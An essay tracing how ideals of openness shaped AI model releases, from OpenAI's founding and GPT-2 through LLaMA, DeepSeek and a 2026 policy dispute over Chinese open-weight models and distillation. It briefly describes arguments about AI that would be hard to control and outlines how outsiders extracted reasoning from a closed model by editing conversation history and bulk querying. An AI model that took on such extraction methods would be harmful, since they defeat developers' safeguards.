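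Alexander made two assumptions explicit. One was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it almost at once. In his example, a program as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He argued from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. The other was that such a machine would be very hard to control, so nobody would really be "using" it. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to steer.

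He was less careful about the danger the founders had in mind. He expected governments to break up any company that became too powerful, and said he could live with Google taking over the world, given the alternative. But a government might prefer to use the company's AI for its own ends rather than break the company up.

On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in its defence when Musk sued. The main text of its post omits Sutskever's next remark, that sharing everything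 was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

Three weeks after Altman promised Levy that everyone would get everything, OpenAI's leaders privately agreed that openness was temporary. They didn't hide this completely, because on an early, undated version of its mission page, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns.

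### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the founders' argument in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He divided the danger into a control problem (getting an AI to do what its designers intend) and a political problem (getting the people who control it to serve the common good).

He argued that openness makes the control problem harder because it makes the race closer. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. If making a finished AI safe takes six months of extra work, a laboratory with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

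He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw and fail together. At some level of technology, attack may also be much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and nobody could afford to protect against it, each additional person with the means would make its release more likely.

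Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take control of the future. He was less sure that it helps small players. When everyone has the algorithms, power goes to whoever owns the most computers, usually governments and rich companies. But if only one clever idea is still missing, openness gives a small team a better chance of finding it. He was more certain about safety techniques, which he thought nearly everyone should publish.

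Alexander's argument depends on AI leaping ahead in a month, while Bostrom's requires only a final stretch of development in which a few months' lead matters. Musk and Altman needed that stretch to be slow enough, and the competitors close enough, for other people's AIs to respond. Between 2015 and 2025, AI improved over years, with several companies close behind one another, which looks more like Musk and Altman's picture than Alexander's. This doesn't answer Bostrom, because he was warning about close competition.

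He also noticed a difficulty with changing course. Sutskever had proposed that a laboratory publish early, when little is at stake, and close later. But one reason to be open was to assure everyone that nobody would monopolise AI, and a policy the laboratory can reverse gives no such assurance. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found people inside and outside the AI safety community divided on how open to be.

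### Seven releases

Over the next decade, developers published many models, for various reasons. The table shows how strong the evidence is that an earlier movement influenced each release. "Direct" means that a person, citation, legal text or institution links the release to the movement.

| Release | What outsiders could download | Link to free software or open source | Link to the counterculture |
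|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Small versions first, later the full model | Direct: an adapted MIT licence | None |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI, 2022) | The full model | Direct: the Apache licence | Shared wording: "hackers" |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, 2022) | The full model, with some uses banned | Shared wording: "open source" | Shared wording: "the people" |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | Code for everyone, weights for approved researchers | Direct: Stallman's GPL, for the code | None |
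| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | The full model, with conditions | Direct: Mark Zuckerberg cites Linux | None |
| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | The full model | Direct: the MIT licence | Shared wording: "garage" |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | The full models | Direct: the Apache licence | Shared wording: "individual empowerment" |

AI developers clearly inherited open source, and through it some of Stallman's work. A borrowed licence is good evidence that a practice was passed on, but it is poor evidence of a shared conviction, since a company may choose a licence because its lawyers know it. The last column shows only shared wording. The habit of sharing code at MIT is older than the *Whole Earth Catalog*, so a company could publish weights under an open source licence without any influence from the Catalog.

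### GPT-2 and the "curious hacker"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the weights, the dataset and the training code because people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

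OpenAI then released a version with 345 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. At each stage it looked for misuse and considered who could already train a similar model. In May, for example, it judged that many groups could build a model as good as the 345-million version, so publishing that version would add little danger. Zimmermann had made the same kind of argument for PGP. Although others had published larger models by November, OpenAI still released the full weights to help people detect GPT-2's output and to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

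OpenAI had taken its model of responsible publication from biotechnology and computer security, while its critics mostly appealed to the customs of science. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, noted that AI researchers usually shared their trained models, and that most academics in the field reacted badly, some suspecting a bid for publicity. Bostrom traces the scientific custom to what the sociologist Robert Merton called the "communist norm". He adds that young researchers also have a selfish motive to publish, because it shows future employers what they can do, so a laboratory that wants the best of them has to let them publish.

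Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which society must restrict, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang also argued that researchers need the model to check OpenAI's results and build on them. His distinction works better for a single faked story than for spam, which wastes people's time even when they don't believe it, and it wouldn't cover a model that could help build a weapon. A reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself.

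None of this depended on the counterculture, but in March 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had backed Bernstein and once had Brand on its board, criticised how OpenAI had handled the release. The EFF didn't say whether OpenAI should have published the weights.

That June a student named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy on 1 July. He had spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, using free computing power from Google. In an essay with "the Curious Hacker" in its title, he explained his reasons and asked readers to talk him out of it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion with the same title as Leahy's next essay, describes what followed. Researchers at OpenAI talked with him for an hour without changing his mind. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him that researchers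 would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by the time somebody built something truly dangerous, and that this mattered more than GPT-2 itself. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the model.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. Still, his argument was unusual. He called himself and OpenAI's researchers "curious hackers" and thought restraint was hard for them because hackers like doing cool things fast.

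GPT-2 itself posed little danger. Five years later, anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, concluded that people can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

### Hobbyists again

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its much larger 2020 model. It sold access through a service and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. In July, Leahy and a few others who had met on the chat platform Discord set out to build a public replacement. He had jokingly proposed that they "give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days", according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. Their group, EleutherAI, consisted mainly of software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. EleutherAI's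 history of its first year calls the effort a "little hobby project" started by "a few bored nerds". They wanted a comparable model that anyone could use and study, so that a company could not hide its dangers.

EleutherAI's members resemble the Homebrew Computer Club more than anyone else in this story does. The Open Source Initiative called them "self-described hackers" in an interview, which is a direct institutional link to the open source movement. However, the interview took place after EleutherAI had released its largest model, so it can't explain why the group began. The members don't seem to have needed earlier groups to inspire them. They liked GPT-3, couldn't have it and thought it would be fun to build a similar model.

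Unlike the Homebrew hobbyists, EleutherAI's members couldn't buy their own machine. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, whose weights it released in February 2022, on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it. With 20 billion parameters, the model was still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Its reliance on borrowed hardware made EleutherAI more like Resource One, which had depended on a computer that Transamerica no longer needed.

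In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company Runway and academics in Munich had helped to develop it. It ran on a good gaming computer, so for the first time many people could run an impressive generative model at home. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, told the *New York Times* that he trusted people and the community more than a centralised, unelected body to control such a powerful technology. The company's slogan, "AI by the people, for the people", seems to come from Abraham Lincoln, though it also sounds like Brand's announcement that computers were coming to the people. The model's licence banned a list of harmful uses, so it did not meet Stallman's requirement that users be free to run a program for any purpose.

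Six weeks later, on 1 October, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to suggest releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. In the email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the Musk lawsuit, he proposed doing it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Users would have got the same model whatever the motive, but this was nearly the opposite of the argument he had given Levy in 2015, when he wanted many AIs from many developers. OpenAI didn't release such a model for almost three years.

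### LLaMA leaks

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a contribution to open science. The company said many researchers couldn't study large language models because they lacked the hardware, and it offered smaller ones, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, that performed well for their size. It licensed the code for running them under Stallman's GPL. Researchers had to apply for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial research.

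About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In March a programmer named Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask why it had taken so few precautions.

The leak resembles the copying of Altair BASIC. Whoever posted LLaMA broke Meta's terms, and the copies helped make the model a standard among hobbyists. But Meta reacted differently from Gates, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 with a licence that let nearly everyone use it commercially for free.

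### Zuckerberg's case for Linux

Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's policy in July 2024 in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models. The essay starts with Unix, which large companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux won because anyone could modify it and it cost less, and it eventually became more secure and capable. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way.

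He gave developers practical reasons to prefer open models: they could fine-tune the models, keep sensitive data in-house and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its terms. He was also frank about Meta's own interest, which was to avoid building on a rival's platform, as it had been forced to do on Apple's phones. He also made the political argument that open models would stop a few companies from concentrating power.

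Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama to Linux draws directly but selectively on open source history, and he does not mention the counterculture. Llama's licence, unlike the GPL that covers Linux, is not copyleft. It bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The Open Source Initiative has repeatedly objected to Meta calling these models "open source".

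Zuckerberg's safety argument began much as Musk and Altman's had in 2015. He argued that if everyone has access to similar models, bad actors gain no special advantage. But he expected governments and large institutions to stop them, rather than ordinary people's AIs, because institutions could run the same models on far more computers. This is more realistic than the 2015 argument, since it doesn't require everyone to be equally powerful, but it gives up much of what made that argument attractive. Bostrom had predicted that sharing the algorithms would leave power with whoever owned the most hardware, and Zuckerberg presented that concentration of power as a safeguard.

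### DeepSeek, and OpenAI's return

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek described its training method and published the weights under the MIT licence, which is similar to the licence that had let computer companies make their versions of the X Window System proprietary.

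Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had given his reasons to a Chinese business publication the previous summer. He said secrecy wouldn't protect the company for long, because even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's staff as its real advantage and said engineers feel proud when other people build on their work. He called open source a matter of culture more than business, and thought giving things away would attract talented people. Musk and Sutskever had also valued openness for recruitment. When DeepSeek published more of its software that February, it promised "pure garage-energy" and no ivory towers. Silicon Valley's garage story had evidently reached Hangzhou, but an advertising phrase is weak evidence of why the company had released R1 a month earlier.

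R1 embarrassed OpenAI. Less than two weeks after its release, Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed and open source wasn't the company's highest priority. Later in 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he was asked whether the move away from openness had been unnecessary, and he hinted that open models were coming.

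On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger had about 117 billion parameters and ran on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller could run on a good laptop. OpenAI had tested the larger one for misuse before publishing it. The company said it wanted to help smaller organisations and poorer countries that couldn't afford closed models, and to have the world build on American technology and "democratic" values. The second reason is about competition with China and has no precedent in the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Brand had aimed at individuals rather than the government.

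But Altman also wrote, "We believe in individual empowerment", and added that people should be able to control and modify their own AI when they need to. He had used the same phrase to Musk in June 2015 and to Levy that December. This is good evidence that the idea survived inside OpenAI, or at least that Altman still found it useful. He expected most people to keep using ChatGPT because it was more convenient. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, and did not release its weights.

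## Who appeals to the ideal in the open-weights dispute of 2026?

By the summer of 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, not from OpenAI or Meta. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chan thought the Trump administration worried more about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. But most of the alternatives to those companies were Chinese.

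### From Kimi K3 to an open letter

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were again trying to limit Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 they had considered four ways to do it:

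- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American users who had no licence.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office could publish a warning about them.
- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
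- Commerce could use its powers over domestic supply chains.

Colleagues who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

That same week Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, which would let the government punish particular Chinese companies while still supporting open weights in general.

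On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that day, in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, that the letter had about 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and IBM. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The list later grew to more than 200 organisations, but Anthropic did not sign.

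OpenAI's support had limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a spokesperson had said a few days earlier that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not spelled out.

### Who is supposed to benefit?

The people and bodies that Nvidia and the other signatories expect to gain from open weights are mostly organisations.

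| Beneficiary | What the signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Start-ups, established businesses, universities and public institutions | Advanced models without the cost of training one or paying top prices for every task |
| Customers | Control of their data and no dependence on one provider |
| Factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms and main street businesses | AI in their everyday work |
| Researchers and developers | A chance to examine models, find flaws and build safeguards |
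| Defenders against cyberattacks | Models comparable to those the attackers use |
| The United States | Leadership, prosperity and "sovereignty" |

The "customers" are organisations too, since the signatories want them to run models "wherever their business requirements demand". The word "organization" occurs five times in the text, counting plurals, while "individual", "citizen" and "freedom" do not occur. Individual people appear in three places: "anyone" can download an open-weight model and run it "on their own infrastructure", "Americans" should have more control over the technology they rely on, and AI may become safer if "more people" can test it.

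Because this is a letter from companies to policymakers about a trade dispute, its focus on the economy is unsurprising and doesn't prove that the signatories are indifferent to individuals. Two of them, Ollama and LM Studio, make software for running models on one's own computer. But in its two pages, the letter hardly uses the argument for open weights that Stewart Brand would have put first.

The argument has moved away from Brand's hope that individuals would need institutions less. The letter's signatories write that open source gave American engineers and entrepreneurs the knowledge on which they "built their institutional sovereignty", and they want institutions to depend less on each other. A hospital that runs its own model instead of renting one from OpenAI is a good example. Its patients may benefit, but they have no more say over the model than before.

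The signatories make modest practical requests of policymakers: to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They do not mention China. The letter does not commit signatories to publishing models of their own, so OpenAI and Google could sign it without changing what they sold.

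### Open source in the 1980s

The letter begins with "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged a belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Christine Peterson coined the term "open source" in 1998, so nobody in the 1980s used it to describe themselves. Richard Stallman, the best-known person who fits the description, still rejects the label.

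The signatories get the name wrong, and they make a bigger mistake about motives. Stallman's case for GNU was moral and did not depend on shared code advancing faster. The signatories credit the pioneers with wanting developers to "study, modify, and improve" software, which is close to his four freedoms, but they defend the result as useful to the internet, large technology companies, federal agencies and the US military. They attribute to the free software movement the reasons that the open source movement adopted later.

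Huang compared possible restrictions on AI with the threat to open source in the 1980s. The choice of decade is also odd because the restrictions Stallman fought then came from companies, through copyright and non-disclosure agreements. The export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a much closer precedent for a government that considers published code a danger to national security. Citing them would have been less comfortable, since it would have reminded officials that the government once classed freely available code as a weapon.

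The letter still has a lineage from open source. Its signatories include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Red Hat and EleutherAI, which have built or maintained open source software. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, is not on the list.

### What Anthropic wants

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

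Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear applies whether or not the model is open. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

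He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can add to the risk, since nobody can monitor how people use the models or withdraw them. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce the risk. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his aim.

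Instead of a ban he asks for three measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He argues that China cannot build better models than America's without American chips.
- **Distillation.** The government should act against industrial-scale operations. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly make up for the chips they lack and get within a few months of the best American models.
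- **Testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he wants tests to settle the question for each model.

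Other companies had some reason to be suspicious. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is compatible with Amodei's statement, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still want the government to restrict the Chinese firms that publish them.

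### Would these measures gut open models?

Masnick (2026) thought the statement amounted to an indirect ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the blog Techdirt two days later, he wrote that Amodei wants to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible".

Masnick's best argument is that a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors, because if mandatory tests find dangerous capabilities, they will find them however a model acquired them. He also expects mandatory testing to turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. He thinks the history of open source shows that publication leads to quicker security fixes, and he sees little evidence from Amodei that AI is different.

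The argument about distillation counters Amodei's worry about misuse, but Amodei supports the crackdown mainly to slow down a rival state, which no safety test would help to do. The argument about testing costs is weaker than it looks, since Amodei would exempt start-ups and universities, though not Moonshot. A testing rule also has to cover foreign developers who refuse to take part. If it forbids Americans to use untested models, it bans those developers' models, though not open weights as a category. Amodei recognizes this difficulty and says that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's agreement.

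How much damage the measures would do depends on how far the best open models rely on distillation, which was disputed. In November a report by two House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Masnick had talked to several people who didn't see how K3 could come from Fable 5, which had been on sale only briefly and offline for part of that time. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. If the House committees are right, Masnick is also right about the damage, because a successful crackdown would deprive the public of some of its best free models. If Moonshot did most of the work itself, its models would survive a crackdown well enough, and the accusation of theft would be much weaker.

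### Is distillation like copying BASIC?

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The developer then trains a model of its own to make those answers more probable. If an answer consists of the pieces of text y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces this error:

L = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) − …

Here p is the probability that the new model assigns to each piece, given the prompt and the pieces before it. The error falls as the new model assigns higher probability to the old model's output.

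Bessent's talk of theft recalls Bill Gates's 1976 complaint that hobbyists were stealing Altair BASIC. Altair BASIC and Fable were both expensive to develop, and if the accusation against Moonshot is right, outsiders found a cheap way to get the benefit of each and then passed it on. Dan Sokol gave away paper tapes of Altair BASIC at the Homebrew Computer Club, and Moonshot would have published what it learned from Fable as part of K3's weights.

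But Sokol's tapes held exact copies of Gates's program, whereas a distilled model has its own weights, and its developer still needs chips, engineers and a decent model to start from. Distilling BASIC would have meant typing thousands of programs into Gates's version, recording the output, and building another version that gave the same results. That is closer to Tiny BASIC, whose programmers also wrote their own version of an existing language, though they worked from a published design and didn't need to record the output of anyone's product.

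Consent is another difference. The signatories of the July letter place distillation in a "long tradition" of building on existing technology that they associate with open source. Open source licences give people the author's permission to build on software, and some model licences also permit distillation. Anthropic gives its competitors no such permission, and the House committees say that Chinese developers got around this with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The signatories also treat "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern. Much of the complaint is therefore about fraud and broken contracts, whereas Gates's was about copying.

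Gates mainly wanted hobbyists to pay him. Payment would not satisfy Amodei, who objects to a rival state catching up. Moonshot also differs from the hobbyists because it sells a competing service, whereas a club member with a $400 kit was an amateur who might never have bought BASIC.

Techdirt adds that companies like Anthropic built their models from other people's writing, and that Anthropic paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. Gates and Paul Allen, by contrast, wrote their own code. Anyone who calls distillation theft has to explain how training on a chatbot's answers differs from training on a novelist's books, though the charge of hypocrisy doesn't show that distillation is harmless. Masnick treats both as learning. A critic could point to the false accounts, but that is an objection to deception and wouldn't apply to a company that distilled openly.

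Anthropic has since relied partly on technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures from October that stop users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, detect bulk collection and charge for some malicious requests. Anthropic said these measures cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but also lost it some revenue and inconvenienced legitimate users. Microsoft had also largely solved its problem without the law's help, by changing how it sold BASIC.

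### What the government did

The companies' campaign worked, at least for a time. According to The Decoder, officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and even a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry, officials turned to making American models more competitive. The White House's AI framework, released in early August, lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, Axios reported.

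Congress and the agencies were more wary of China. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The same month Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 1 October two representatives introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban at the Defense Department, including on models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Zhou found that by mid-October neither ban was law and the Commerce Department had not blacklisted any Chinese company over distillation.

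In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips, as Amodei had wanted. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rules require overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users, and they add licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A few days earlier Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

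The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to cheap network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress had warned against it, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models will be worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The firms they examined included DoorDash, which had signed the July letter.

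Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also want an American open-weight programme. So they object to where the models come from, and they warn that a company that adopts a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. Ted Nelson made much the same point about computers, and he would have wanted people to ask about the assumptions in a model from California too.

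### Xi's appeal to openness

Xi Jinping also appealed to openness when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, a week before the letter. *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) reports that he encouraged "open-source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and urged other countries to oppose stretching national security too far. He wanted a "symphony of global cooperation" instead of a solo by one country, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places.

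The beneficiaries Xi describes are mainly nations, especially poorer ones that might otherwise depend on American companies. The House committees see a plan to make these nations depend on China instead. The committees cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

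Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disputes the conclusion some observers drew from the speech, that China had committed itself to open weights. He traces the phrase about open source to a government plan from 2017, before large language models existed, and points out that Xi's next heading was about security and control. Chinese policy regularly calls for both openness and control and leaves officials to balance them. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that it has so far judged the risk of models like K3 acceptable. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

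Webster also doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models. Chinese platforms check people's identities, the models have political limits built into their weights, and the best ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. These conditions are far from the ideal of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. A Chinese developer publishes weights because the state allows it, and a Chinese citizen who downloads them still has to speak on networks the state monitors. For now, people in America can publish and download the same weights without official permission.

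### "It will be homebrew, again"

Few people in the dispute mention the 1970s. The blogger jerryz does in *Homebrew, Again*, written in June 2026, before K3 or the letter. After driving past the Palo Alto garage where Hewlett and Packard started, jerryz recalls Steve Wozniak taking his boards to the Homebrew Computer Club and sums up the idea behind personal computing as "you own your tools. You don't rent them."

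By that standard, jerryz argues, things have gone backwards. A bank in 1970 might have rented its computer from IBM, but it kept its data, procedures and applications in-house. A start-up built on a closed model rents even its ability to reason about its work, and the provider can change the price or end access. A person chatting to such a model is using a $3,000 laptop as a terminal. Hobbyists can already run fairly good models at home, though slowly and with some fuss. With the line "The Altair just shipped," jerryz compares their position to that of home-computer hobbyists in 1975.

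This is Brand's argument nearly unchanged, and jerryz knows where it comes from, so the lineage is documented. jerryz simplifies the history a little by saying that personal computing was "ideological before it was a product", since the people who made the Altair had no such ideology. The blog post also predicts that AI will move back to people's own machines, for three reasons that don't depend on ideology, a club or a campaign: the chips are improving, most tasks don't need the best model, and a distant data centre can't answer as fast as a local machine.

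jerryz cites the coding tool Cursor as an example of a business taking control. Cursor started by reselling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and later trained its own on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The House committees cite Cursor's developer, Anysphere, as an example of American companies' growing reliance on China. Both can be right, because nobody can take away Anysphere's copy of K2.5, but Anysphere can't count on Moonshot to publish its next model.

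### What is left of the 1970s ideal

Brand's self-reliance is the part of the ideal that has lasted best, though those seeking it are now usually companies or countries. People also want independence from fewer institutions. Brand complained of powerful institutions in general, including the government, whereas the July letter's signatories complain of a few AI suppliers. The signatories cite the military's use of open source as a point in its favour, which would have surprised Fred Moore, the draft resister who helped start the Homebrew Computer Club.

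Nelson demanded that ordinary people understand computers, but that is now left to specialists. In the letter, researchers and developers inspect models and report flaws, and everyone else benefits from their work. Even jerryz expects most people to use whatever model comes with their operating system, so they would have a tool of their own without knowing much about it.

Community use has almost disappeared. The closest the letter comes to it is a request for shared datasets and computing power for start-ups and researchers, not for a neighbourhood that wants to run its own service as Resource One did.

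Amodei wants to test all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, American or Chinese, which is surprisingly close to Ivan Illich's idea of limiting a dangerous tool whoever owns it. But Amodei also cares a great deal about who has the chips, and he wants to use tests to determine which models are too dangerous, whereas Illich would have left that decision to citizens.

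## Can one person own, run and understand a downloaded model?

Almost anyone can download an open-weight model, and in late 2026 a person with a good home computer can run a fairly capable one and change how it behaves. Their control is limited, though, because even specialists only partly understand such models, and rebuilding a large one takes an institution's budget.

### Memory and money

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in memory. The calculation is simple:

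memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 8 billion parameters need about 4 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1,400 gigabytes, or 1.4 terabytes. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

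An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold the 8-billion-parameter model. K3 needs much more hardware. Featherless, which sells access to hosted models and so benefits if running models at home looks hard, recommends two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The servers would cost about $740,000 to buy, or about $50,000 a month to rent. A commenter on Moonshot AI's page for K3 suggested instead linking sixteen of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, for a little over $100,000.

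K3 doesn't use all its weights at once. Most of its layers contain 896 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model picks 16 of them for each token, or piece of text. As a result, only 104 billion parameters take part at each step, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts. Memory also limits speed, since the computer has to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for every token it writes:

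maximum tokens per second = gigabytes read per second ÷ gigabytes per token

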